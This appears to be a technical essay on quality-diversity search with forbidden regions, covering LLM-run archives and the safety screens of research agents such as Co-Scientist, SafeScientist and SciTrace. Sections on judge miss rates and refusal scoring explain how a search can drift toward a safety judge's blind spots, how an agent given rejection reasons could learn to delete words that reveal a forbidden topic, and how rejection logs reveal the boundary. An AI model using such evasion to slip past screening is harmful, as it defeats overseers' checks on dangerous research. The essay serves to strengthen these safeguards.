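In a closed run, every parent cell is permitted. If 20 percent of parents come from the edge and a quarter of their children are forbidden, the crossing rate is 5 percent. The rate doubles if 40 percent of parents come from the edge or if half of the edge parents' children are forbidden, but only the first change means that the search has moved to the edge. The estimates also depend on cell size. Gašperov and Đurasević warn that with too few cells, nearly all children stay in their parent's cell, while with too many, many cells are never visited.

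The hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Parents near the block | Position of elites within their cells | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing attracts the search | Same share in sterile and closed runs | No shift | Steady once the archive is full |
| Empty cells attract novelty selection | Larger share in closed runs than in sterile ones, possibly in waves | No shift | Higher in closed runs than in sterile ones |
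| Rewards for discarded children attract selection by past success | Larger share in closed runs than in sterile ones, growing as the archive fills | No shift | Rises late in the run |
| Lost children repel a population that replaces its parents | Smaller share in closed runs than in open ones | Not applicable | Lower than for an evenly spread population |
| The score attracts solutions | Same share under uniform selection | Closer to the block | Higher than with an unrelated score |

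The plots should show early and late parts of each run separately. Otherwise, a search that repeatedly rushes to the edge and leaves could look the same as one that spends a constant share of its time there.

Effects of the size we calculated for novelty selection on the small grid would be easy to detect. With 10,000 parents, the random error in a share of about 19 percent is only 0.4 percentage points, far smaller than a rise to 25 percent. Runs would probably differ from each other by more than this error, so each combination needs repeating. The most surprising outcome would be a concentration at the edge under uniform selection when the archive is full and the score is unrelated to position, because none of the mechanisms described so far would explain it.

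## What changes when the forbidden region is a research topic?

In the examples so far, a program could calculate whether a candidate broke a rule. A research idea is a piece of text, so a person or a model has to read it to decide what it is about, how good it is and whether its topic is forbidden. In recent archives, a language model writes the candidates and also makes these judgments.

### Archives run by language models

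*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites for opinion pieces, poems and short stories. In one experiment it evolved stories about a spy and a politician, and sorted them by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic. The loop works as follows:

1. A language model writes the first texts after seeing three hand-picked examples.
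2. The algorithm picks a random elite and puts it into a prompt, typically beginning "Here is a random example of". The model responds with a new text of the same sort.
3. A model answers a question about the new text, such as whether it is romance or horror. The program records how probable the model makes each answer, and the logarithm of this probability serves as the descriptor.
4. The model also answers yes or no to a question about quality, and the program turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score.
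5. The text competes for its cell as in ordinary MAP-Elites.

In runs of 2,000 rounds, QDAIF filled more of the grid with good texts than methods without an archive did. Human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements.

A designer could sort research ideas by topic in the same way. Current archives mostly hold computer programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Google mentions MAP-Elites and separate "islands" of solutions as inspirations for AlphaEvolve's archive but gives no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, gives each island its own grid, with descriptors such as program complexity. The grid seems to matter, because a similar system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results and could not do so with a single pool of the highest-scoring programs.

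Some of these archives also use language models to score quality. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) used OpenEvolve on a research mathematics problem, with a score that combined test results and a language model's evaluation. Researchers have built archives over prohibited categories for safety testing, as in the work on Llama 3 that LORIA lists.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a newer system that uses agents, which are language models that design and run experiments over many steps. Its archive records every program an agent submits, including those that fail evaluation, along with the agent's description of the program. Only successful programs compete for cells in the grid. If a designer banned a topic only from the grid, the ban could keep forbidden ideas out of the grid, but they would all remain in the archive's record.

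Some of these systems already check each new program before adding it to the database. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reviews the program and rejects it if it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Only programs that pass are added and become parents. A topic ban could use the same check, but the reviewer would have to recognise a forbidden idea instead of a scoring exploit.

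### How research systems screen topics

Systems that propose whole research projects do screen for prohibited topics, although they use tournaments or step-by-step pipelines instead of a grid.

Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. Language models criticise the hypotheses, compare them in pairs in a tournament and develop the winners further. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes two points at which the system applies a prohibition. The system rejects unsafe goals before the search begins. It also reviews each hypothesis, even if the goal was safe, and doesn't enter unsafe ones in the tournament, develop them or show them to the user. A separate component monitors the overall direction of the research and alerts the user if it becomes unsafe.

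A hypothesis kept out of the tournament has no direct descendants, but it may still influence later ideas. In the published pseudocode, the program saves each hypothesis before reviewing it. Another step then gathers all the reviews, summarises their common criticisms and adds the summary to the prompts of the other components. Unless the program leaves out the reviews of unsafe hypotheses, those reviews can shape what the system proposes next. They could steer it away from a forbidden topic, or show it which features to change to pass the next review.

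Co-Scientist also reads its existing hypotheses to find areas it hasn't explored. As in novelty search, the result depends on whether forbidden solutions count as neighbours. A forbidden topic looks explored if the list of existing hypotheses includes the refused ones, but otherwise it looks unexplored however often the system has tried it.

To test how the system screens goals, Gottweis and colleagues used language models to write 1,200 dangerous or unethical goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones. They report that the system passed all checks. The safe goals matter because a screen that rejected everything would also catch every dangerous goal. But the test covered the goals that users enter, and an archive depends more on screening the ideas that arise during the search.

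*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Illinois with four checkpoints, which screen the user's request, monitor the discussion in which several agents develop an idea, check the use of scientific tools and review the finished paper. One of the filters labels a request "pass", "warning" or "reject". A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring, so the system deliberately works on some topics near the edge of the forbidden region.

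A rejected request ends the process, so later ideas can't build on it. The other checkpoints mostly correct the work. The discussion monitor intervenes with ethical advice, and the final reviewer has the paper revised, so a problematic draft is the direct parent of the approved version. In a test on 20 tasks from each of six fields, revised papers scored 44 percent higher for ethics than the drafts.

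Zhu and colleagues also ran SafeScientist on 20 risky biology tasks. It refused 90 percent of them and had an average safety score of 4.83 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for a version that didn't screen requests. But each refusal automatically scored 5, so the 18 refused tasks contributed 90 points to a total of about 96.6. The two accepted tasks must have averaged about 3.3, roughly the same as the version without screening, so the whole improvement came from refusals.

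### Carrying warnings forward

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on SafeScientist. It points out that when a SafeScientist checkpoint raises a concern about an idea, the concern isn't passed on to the next stage. SciTrace keeps a running record of warnings on a five-step scale from "safe" to "block", and consults it at every stage.

SciTrace also checks each tool call against everything the agent has done before. In one biology task, SafeScientist approved three requests that were harmless separately but together suggested work on a dangerous pathogen. SciTrace blocked the third and redirected the agent to a harmless organism. Overall, SciTrace caught 63 of the 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every step but a language model judged the whole sequence unsafe.

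The next table compares the two systems on a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks with risky tools. Each row uses a different underlying language model from 2024.

| Language model | Tasks refused, SafeScientist | Tasks refused, SciTrace | Safe tool calls, SafeScientist | Safe tool calls, SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 92% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 93% | 78.1% | 92.5% |
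| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 94% | 79.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 95% | 81.2% | 94.7% |

Swaminathan and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 12 to 20 percent for Co-Scientist, which seems to contradict Google's result. But Google hasn't released the full source code, so Swaminathan's team presumably tested a re-implementation, which may lack Google's screening.

SciTrace is designed so that refused work informs later work. Its record of warnings makes later stages more cautious, and when the system blocks a step, a language model suggests a safe alternative. Compared with SafeScientist, direct refusals rose by 5.9 percentage points and successful redirections rose by 12.2 points. Redirection preserves useful research, but the search then continues from a point close to the idea it has just rejected.

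*OmniScientist* (2026) checks drafts for scientific quality, not forbidden topics, but it shows how strongly a rejection can guide the next attempt. When a draft fails, the program gives the agent the reason, and the agent tries again until the draft passes or its budget runs out. One check rejects claims of absolute novelty, such as "no prior work", and an agent can pass it by deleting the phrase. This is the desired result for a quality check, but an agent that received such feedback from a topic filter could learn to remove the words that revealed the topic.

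### An edge drawn by judgement

When the forbidden region is a research topic, its boundary is wherever a model's answer changes from "permitted" to "forbidden". That may not be where the people who made the rule would put it. A rule that objects must be at least 0.12 metres apart, by contrast, has an exact boundary, and anyone can measure that a layout with a gap of 0.13 metres satisfies it by 0.01 metres.

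*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, cites an audit led by DeLeeuw of how language models respond to requests that border on biosecurity. Refusals depended more on whether a topic was illegal or culturally prominent than on how dangerous it was. They also changed with the request's format, its framing and limits on the length of the answer. A model may therefore refuse a notorious but harmless idea and accept a dangerous but obscure one, which is a particular concern for a search that rewards unfamiliar ideas.

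The distance to such an edge is also uncertain. Suppose a model gives three ideas a 90, 99 and 99.9 percent probability of being forbidden. The gap between the second and third is a tenth of the gap between the first and second. But if the program uses the logarithm of the odds, as some systems do, the values are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, and the gaps are nearly equal. Neither scale measures how much someone would have to change an idea to make it acceptable.

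QDAIF had a milder version of this problem. Equal changes in its scores didn't correspond to equal changes in meaning, so its designers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the scale. They could check the result by reading the stories. A graded penalty would have the same difficulty in ranking forbidden ideas, as would most two-population methods. Even with a good ranking, a graded penalty doesn't by itself keep wholly forbidden cells empty.

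A language model can also move an idea a long way in a single edit. Mutation usually changes a robot design slightly, but a language model can replace the subject of a proposal while keeping its method, so the edge of the forbidden region might include most of the archive.

We can add such jumps to the 10 by 10 grid with the closed 4 by 4 block. Suppose nine in ten children still land one cell away from their parent, but one in ten lands in a random cell on the grid. The crossing rate rises only from 4.8 to 5.9 percent. However, 22 percent of the forbidden candidates now come from parents that aren't next to the block. The four cells at the centre of the block, which no single step could reach before, now receive 0.4 percent of all children.

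The model that assigns ideas to cells can also mislabel them. It may classify a proposal as water treatment because the text describes it that way, even if the method would mainly be useful for something forbidden. Closing the forbidden cells doesn't exclude this idea, just as it can't exclude a numerical property that no descriptor measures. The designer has to screen the content of every idea, and the screen can make the same mistake.

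Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in SciTrace. It looks up earlier safety checks by shared keywords, so it can miss a risk that came up before under a different name. They also compared the language model's safety scores with human labels on 60 tasks. The correlation was about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in physics and materials science.

Some forbidden ideas may be spread across several cells. Each step in SciTrace's 80 unsafe sequences looked harmless on its own. An archive could similarly store two permitted ideas that become dangerous when a reader combines them, and a filter that checks one candidate at a time wouldn't detect the danger.

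### One miss in 300 attempts

A small error rate becomes important when a search runs for a long time. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 1 percent of forbidden ideas and that its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all of n forbidden ideas is 0.99ⁿ, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 300, the chance of at least one miss is 95 percent, and the average number of misses is three. Only forbidden candidates count as attempts. At the crossing rate of 4.8 percent from the grid example, 300 attempts would take about 6,300 rounds. A run of 2,000 rounds, as in the QDAIF experiments, would include about 95 attempts and have a 62 percent chance of at least one miss. To keep the chance below 5 percent over 300 attempts, the judge could miss no more than about one in 5,850 forbidden ideas.

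The published tests can't establish a rate that low. SciTrace's best result was a 95 percent refusal rate on risky tasks. If the other 5 percent were all misses and a search produced similar ideas, 59 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one miss. Google's result is much better, but even if Co-Scientist rejected all 1,200 dangerous goals, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.25 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, 300 attempts would give a 53 percent chance of at least one miss.

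Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a search produces many variants of the same idea. If the judge misses one variant, it will probably miss others like it. The table keeps the average miss rate at 1 percent but changes how the errors are related:

| 300 forbidden ideas | Chance of at least one miss | Average number of misses if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| All judged independently | 95% | 3.2 |
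| 30 groups of 10 variants, with the same verdict for a whole group | 26% | 11.5 |
| One group of 300 variants, all with the same verdict | 1% | 300 |

Correlated errors therefore make a run with no misses more likely, but they also increase the number of misses in a run that fails. The average number of misses is three in every row.

A second judge also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first judge's. If two judges each miss 1 percent of ideas and their errors are independent, both will miss the same idea once in 10,000 times, which reduces the chance of at least one miss in 300 attempts to 3 percent. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 95 percent. Figures from Zhu and colleagues show that the errors of two real filters were correlated. On the unaltered requests in their benchmark, one filter missed 20.8 percent and the other 15.8 percent. If the errors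 had been independent, both filters would have missed 3.3 percent, or about 8 of the 240 tasks. The combined filter, which rejected a request if either one flagged it, missed 13.3 percent, or 32 tasks.

SciTrace uses the same language model to do the research and to judge its safety. This probably increases the correlation, since a model that misses the danger in an idea while writing it may also miss it when judging it.

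### A miss becomes a parent

If the judge fails to flag a forbidden idea in a system that answers separate requests, the mistake affects only one response. In a quality-diversity search, the archive stores the idea as an elite, and the search generates new ideas from it until a better one takes its cell. Plain MAP-Elites never re-evaluates an elite, so the judge won't catch the mistake later.

Suppose one forbidden idea has entered a full archive of 84 cells and the algorithm picks parents uniformly. Over the next 10,000 rounds, the idea will be the parent about 120 times if nothing replaces it. If three quarters of its children are also forbidden, it produces about 90 forbidden candidates. If the judge's errors are independent, it misses about one of them. But the children may inherit whatever misled the judge, such as a harmless-sounding description. If the judge misses half of them, about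 45 pass, and those that win a place in the archive become parents too.

The search breeds new ideas only from those the judge has passed, so it tends to move towards the judge's blind spots. The judge's miss rate can therefore rise above the 1 percent that a test on separate ideas would measure. The table of correlated errors doesn't include this effect, because it assumes the search produces the same ideas whatever the judge decides.

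A missed forbidden idea can also influence new ideas without being their parent. According to *GAE* (2026), OpenEvolve shows the language model several of the best elites along with the parent. If a forbidden idea scores well enough to be included, it can influence the children of unrelated cells. The islands in *AgenticEvolve* occasionally exchange their highest-scoring elites, so a forbidden idea missed on one island could reach the others as a suggestion.

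### Control and creativity

Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably constrain a search designed to produce surprises. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued that open-ended search, which keeps innovating as biological evolution does, has its own safety problems. In particular, they asked whether people can control its creativity predictably without making it useless. Clune and Lehman had helped to develop MAP-Elites and novelty search, and the paper aimed to make such methods safe, not to stop work on them.

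*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that open-ended systems trade control for creativity because they lack explicit guidance towards safe results. Constraints that worked early on may also stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating them. The paper adds that the system's goals can change over time and emerge from the interaction of its parts, which makes them harder to align with human values than a fixed objective.

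*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for building open-ended systems. It acknowledges that they could create dangerous knowledge if nobody directs them, and that the danger grows if they can act in the world. But it treats open-ended search as an especially ambitious form of exploration, and suggests that existing methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning may help, including ways to limit a system's side effects.

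The pessimistic argument applies only partly to an archive of research ideas. The designer chooses the topics and the scoring question in advance, and MAP-Elites doesn't change them. This gives people more control than they have over a system that invents its own goals. But the point about outdated constraints does apply. A stored idea may become dangerous months later, when someone publishes a missing step, and a filter that tests only new candidates would never retest it.

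Safe exploration depends on knowing which actions are dangerous, or at least noticing when danger is near. A robot that can measure its distance from a wall can do this. For a research topic, the warning has to come from the same kind of fallible judgement as the ban itself, so methods from robotics may not transfer easily.

Developers of research systems treat the problem as open. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes a system that writes complete machine-learning papers, says the field urgently needs to prioritise research on making such systems explore safely, and cites Ecoffet and colleagues.

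*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a method for finding sensible research ideas that scientists are unlikely to think of. An idea may be unexplored because nobody has noticed it or because researchers avoid it for ethical or safety reasons, and the method cannot distinguish between these cases. Creativity and control therefore conflict directly in fields with dangerous applications, where the method could seek out ideas that researchers have deliberately avoided. The paper applies the method only to machine-learning literature, where it considers recombining published ideas low-risk, and calls for a dedicated safety analysis before anyone extends it to more dangerous fields. It also recommends screening both the combinations of ideas and the finished proposals before release, in addition to relying on the language model's refusals.

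## How can search be kept away from the edge, and at what cost?

A search that discards forbidden candidates can still work right beside the forbidden region, and in the grid example 4.8 percent of children land inside it. To lower that figure, a designer can change which cells are open, how the search picks parents, how it makes children or which children it evaluates. Three of the remedies below are proposals based on the small-grid calculations: a buffer of closed cells, marking forbidden places as visited, and picking edge parents less often. We know of no experiment that has tried them on an archive with a forbidden region. Repair, restricted operators and predictors are established techniques, though mostly for other purposes.

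### A buffer of closed cells

The first proposal is to close more cells than the rule requires. Adding a ring one cell wide turns the closed 4 by 4 block into a 6 by 6 block and closes 20 of the 84 permitted cells, or 24 percent. A child that moves one cell can no longer reach the original block from an open cell, so the crossing rate falls to zero.

The search now runs into the ring instead. Of the 64 cells still open, 24 share a side with the ring, and a quarter of the children from those 24 land in it. The algorithm therefore rejects 24/(64 × 4), or 9.4 percent, of all candidates, although none of the rejected ones breaks the original rule. Whatever drew the search to the old edge will also draw it to the new one, where crossing does no harm.

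Longer steps can still cross the buffer ring. If one child in ten lands in a random cell, as may happen when a language model rewrites an idea, 1.6 percent of candidates reach the original block, compared with 5.9 percent without the ring. A wider ring wouldn't help, because these jumps can start anywhere.

The buffer may also exclude the best solutions. If the score rises up to a limit at 0.6 and the buffer starts at 0.55, the archive loses the highest-scoring solutions. In return, the designer gets some protection if the limit was set too high. If everything above 0.55 turns out to be harmful, the buffer has already kept those solutions out of the archive.

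The buffer's width can vary with the uncertainty of the predictions. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) describes a search for forces that bring aircraft parts into shape without damaging them. A statistical model predicts a safety margin μ for each combination of forces, with uncertainty σ, and the search admits a combination only if μ is at least βσ. With β = 2, a prediction with an uncertainty of 0.1 needs a margin of at least 0.2, and one with an uncertainty of 0.5 needs a margin of at least 1. But the method also has a separate term that favours combinations near the safety boundary, to encourage exploration there, so the search can still gather at the edge of the buffer.

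### Marking forbidden places as visited

The second proposal, for novelty selection, would be to place markers in the forbidden region, which are descriptor values with no solution attached. In the example with solutions at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the solution at 10 had a novelty of 2.5, compared with 1.5 in the interior, because it had no neighbours beyond the limit. If the program placed markers at 11 and 12, the four nearest neighbours of the solution at 10 would be at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2, and its novelty would fall to 1.5. The markers have to extend far enough into the forbidden region. With a marker at 11 only, the distances would be 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the novelty would be 1.75.

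On a grid, the equivalent is to count closed cells as filled. Markers make the edge less attractive to the search but don't repel it, so some edge cells will usually still become parents and produce forbidden children. The designer also has to know the forbidden descriptor values in advance. Otherwise the program can place a marker only where it has already evaluated and rejected a candidate.

The closest test is in *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026). They used Dominated Novelty Search, which has no cells and keeps the solutions that are furthest, on average, from their three nearest neighbours of equal or higher score. In one experiment they mixed in a second measure of crowding, the distance to a limited record of earlier candidates. The QD score fell by 1 to 4 percent on three robot tasks when the second measure had a weight of 25 percent, and by 21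 to 39 percent when it replaced the first measure completely.

The tasks tested had no forbidden region, and the record changed the ranking of solutions everywhere. Markers inside a forbidden region would affect only nearby scores, so they should hinder the search less.

### Picking edge parents less often

The third proposal is to leave every permitted cell open but breed less from those on the edge. In the full grid with the closed block, this has the following effect:

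| Chance of picking an edge cell, compared with any other cell | Crossing rate | Candidates that land in edge cells |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| Half | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| A tenth | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Zero | 0% | 8.8% |

The search can fill all 84 cells even in the last row, because each edge cell has a neighbour further out that can still be a parent. The crossing rate is the same as with the buffer, but the 20 cells that the buffer closes stay open. However, elites on the edge improve more slowly, since fewer candidates compete for their cells.

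A search that never breeds from edge cells can't get through a one-cell-wide corridor between two forbidden regions, because every cell in the corridor is on the edge. It also fails if optimizing the score has moved every elite to the limit, as in the archive sorted by colour, because it has no other parents to choose.

Calamita and colleagues favoured high-scoring parents in a task where a simulated robot has to reach many different positions. When the most favoured parent was about seven times as likely to be picked as the least favoured, the QD score matched that of uniform selection. When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the score fell by 44 percent with an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64 percent with one of 4,096. The loss came from lower coverage, while the best score hardly changed. This suggests that a moderate bias against edge cells would have little effect on the QD score,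 although the experiment tested a bias towards high scores instead.

The curiosity score can make the search select edge cells less often without a list of those cells, provided the program counts forbidden children as failures. It may also improve the search, since selection by curiosity significantly outperformed the other methods in Cully and Demiris's experiment with a six-legged robot learning to walk in every direction. But the score stops keeping the search away from the edge once almost nothing new enters the archive, so a long run would also need an explicit rule.

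### Producing only permitted candidates

Kimbrough and colleagues list three ways to avoid infeasible candidates: using operators that produce fewer of them, using decoders that translate any description into a feasible solution, and repairing the infeasible ones. A decoder is easy to write for a simple limit. If x may not exceed 0.6, the search can vary a number g between 0 and 1 and set x = 0.6g, so every value of g gives a feasible solution. If the search is maximizing x, it will still end up at g = 1, exactly on the limit.

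A program can also redraw each candidate until it passes the constraint test, and only then evaluate it. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, the random layouts used for comparison all respect the clearances between objects. By the earlier estimate, about one random layout in ten passes in the hardest scene, so a program would need around ten draws for each valid layout. This takes little computation when the test only measures distances.

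Repair is more flexible but can be slow. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, used MAP-Elites to arrange shelves in warehouses with up to 200 robots. A valid layout must, among other things, let robots reach every place where they need to stop. After each mutation, a solver looks for the valid layout that differs from the mutated one in the fewest tiles. The solver can take two minutes per layout, and the simulation can take up to ten. To save time, they also trained a neural network to predict what the solver would return. In some cases, the optimised layouts allowed twice as many robots to work in the warehouse.

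Repair by the smallest change always ends at the edge. Suppose the solver changes five tiles. Undoing any one of these changes would give a layout four tiles from the original, and if that layout were valid, the solver would have chosen it. Every repaired layout is therefore one tile away from an invalid one. This hardly matters in the warehouse, where the number of shelves is fixed and removing one shelf makes any layout invalid. Where a prohibition leaves some permitted candidates farther from the edge, it would be better to repair to a point some distance inside the permitted region.

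Repair can also be done by search. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) applies several methods to broken game levels. MAP-Elites and two other search methods repaired every level, while random search succeeded 26 percent of the time. The QD score of MAP-Elites plateaued after about two million evaluations. If those evaluations are themselves harmful, this kind of repair moves the harm from the original search to the repair step.

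Staying inside the permitted region doesn't guarantee the best results either. Kimbrough and colleagues report that, with comparable effort, their two-population method regularly found better solutions than GENOCOP, a well-known program that relies partly on repair.

### Screening with a predictor

When a candidate needs a full evaluation to determine whether it is forbidden, a model that needs less compute can try to predict the result. Suppose the predictor catches 90 percent of forbidden candidates and wrongly rejects 5 percent of permitted ones. At a crossing rate of 4.8 percent, 10,000 candidates include about 476 forbidden ones. The predictor rejects 428 of these and misses 48. It also rejects 476 permitted candidates, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Most of these mistakes would probably fall near the edge, where forbidden and permitted candidates are hardest to tell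 apart, so edge cells would fill slowly.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, tested a simple predictor that rejects a child if the most similar solution evaluated so far was unsafe. The algorithm then generates another child. In runs of 100 evaluations on two mathematical functions, it made as many unsafe evaluations as an algorithm that ignored safety, or slightly fewer. When a single unsafe evaluation ended the run, the method failed early on the harder function.

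They compared it with more cautious methods, which build a statistical model and evaluate only points that the model classifies as safe. Two of these methods also assume a maximum rate L at which safety can change. For example, if a point has a safety value of at least 10, the threshold is 4 and L is 2, every point within a distance of 3 must be safe. Most of the cautious methods made fewer unsafe evaluations, but they tended to get stuck on the harder function. When all the starting points lay in one isolated safe region, none of the algorithms escaped it. Caution near the edge can leave permitted space unexplored, as with the closed column in the grid.

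*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) reports the best result for an archive. A simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction without leaving a circle of two-metre radius. Neural networks predicted where each new gait would take the robot from its current position, and the robot tried only gaits that passed a safety test. Over 10,000 evaluations, the robot took an average of 1.0 steps outside the circle, compared with 908 for ordinary quality-diversity search and 1,039.5 for a version with the same kind of predictions but no safety test. Coverage was slightly higher with the safety test than without it.

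Checking only that the predicted position was inside the circle was relatively unsafe. The robot needed far fewer recoveries under rules that also made it head roughly towards safer ground. The method can also include a buffer, by subtracting a fixed distance from the robot's distance to danger, but Lim and colleagues didn't compare different buffer widths.

Staying safe hindered the search so little in this experiment because the forbidden region was an area of the room rather than part of the archive. A gait that walks to the left is dangerous near the left side of the circle but safe in the middle, so the robot could wait and try it there. Waiting doesn't help with a prohibited design or research topic, which stays prohibited wherever the search is.

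Predictors can also draw search toward the edge. *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens with cells that no solution can reach. The algorithm picks the candidate with the highest expected gain in QD score. Suppose the model gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of landing in a filled cell, where it would add 1 point, and a 40 percent chance of landing in an empty, unreachable cell, where it would seem to add 80. The algorithm then calculates an expected gain of 32.6 instead of 0.6, so it greatly overvalues candidates at the boundary.

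Kent and colleagues correct this by ignoring cells whose probability is below a cut-off that rises towards one half as the model improves. The problem is easier to solve when cells are prohibited, because the designer knows which ones they are and can set their gain to zero.

They also trained a classifier to recognise invalid designs in a task with aircraft wing profiles. Their algorithm tried an average of 83 invalid designs per run of 1,250 evaluations, compared with 373 for an earlier algorithm without a classifier. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole reduction.

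The usual way to improve a predictor is to retrain it on cases it got wrong. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a search that fills a trial archive using predictions, evaluates a sample of it in a simulator and retrains the predictor on the results. This works well if a mistake only wastes computing time. If evaluating a forbidden candidate is itself harmful, the search has to cause harm to find out where the predictions are wrong.

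### Measuring closeness to the forbidden property

Another option is to add a descriptor for how close a solution is to the limit. In the archive sorted by colour, dividing x into six bins would leave only one elite in six at the limit, but the search would have six times as many cells to fill.

The new descriptor also guarantees that the archive collects solutions at the limit, because the last bin for each colour is an ordinary cell. The designer can close that bin and use it as a buffer, so that the elites closest to the limit sit near 0.5. With steps of 0.05, no child then reaches the forbidden region, and the algorithm rejects 10 percent of candidates because they land in the buffer. For research ideas, the buffer depends on a language model's rating of how close an idea comes to the forbidden topic.

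### The methods side by side

The table assumes that the algorithm also discards any forbidden candidate it detects, except under penalties and two populations.

| Method | Generates forbidden candidates? | Evaluates them? | Stores them? | Uses them as parents? | Is the search drawn to the edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | Yes | Yes, unless a prior check is possible | No | No | By novelty or score, not by uniform selection |
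| Penalties | Yes | Yes | Often, in cells with no permitted rival | Often | By score, if the penalty is strong enough to hold it there |
| Two populations | Yes, often in large numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if selection favours small violations |
| Buffer (proposal) | Only through long steps | Only after long steps | No | No | To the rim of the buffer instead |
| Marking as visited (proposal) | Yes | Yes | No, only their positions | No | By score, no longer by novelty |
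| Fewer edge parents (proposal) | Less often | Less often | No | No | Parents less, elites still by score |
| Permitted-only operators and decoders | No | No | No | No | By score |
| Repair | Yes, as drafts | No, if the repair needs no evaluation | No | No, only the repaired versions | Yes, if the repair is minimal |
| Predictor | Yes | Only those it misses | No, if the evaluation reveals them | No, if the evaluation reveals them | Away by caution, towards it by exploration |
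| Closeness descriptor | Yes | Yes | No | No | By score, but only in the last bin |

Several of these methods combine well. A search could use a buffer, pick parents at the buffer's rim less often, and run a predictor to catch longer jumps.

### Choosing by the type of harm

If the only harm would come from an unwanted solution in the final result, the designer can use whichever method finds the best permitted solutions, including one with a second population, and check the archive at the end.

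Search needs stricter methods when testing a candidate can itself cause harm. Kim and colleagues' *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) separates ordinary feasibility constraints from safety constraints, for which every evaluation of an unsafe candidate counts as a failure. Some applications can tolerate a few failures, but others can't. The paper's example is electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting would set back their recovery.

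Discarding a candidate after evaluation is useless in such cases. Operators that produce only permitted candidates are the best choice where they exist. Otherwise, the designer can combine a buffer with a cautious predictor and start far from the boundary. The predictor in the example above isn't good enough on its own, because about one in every 190 candidates the search evaluates would still be forbidden, and a run that has to stop at the first failure would be short.

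A written research idea can be dangerous before anyone judges it, so repair and screening may come too late, since both start from a finished draft. A designer could instead restrict the language model to approved subjects and methods, but a combination of approved parts may still be dangerous.

The third type of harm comes from knowing where the boundary is. A list of rejected candidates shows which small changes turn a permitted idea into a forbidden one. Markers and weights for edge cells contain similar information, and anyone who obtains a predictor can use it to look for forbidden candidates instead of avoiding them. A map of constraint violations like Fioravanzo and Iacca's would even help someone look for the most effective forbidden design.

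Deleting the rejected candidates doesn't remove all of this information. In an otherwise full 10 by 10 map, 16 empty cells in the middle reveal the exact shape of the closed block. If every elite in an archive has x = 0.6, a reader can infer the limit from the elites. A buffer helps because the map then has 36 empty cells, and the reader learns only that the forbidden region is somewhere among them.

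Keeping fewer records makes it harder to notice that a search is clustering near the edge. A designer can partly avoid this problem by testing the selection rules on a harmless substitute region and keeping complete logs of the test. The real search could then record only totals, such as the number of rejected candidates, and not the candidates' content or parents.
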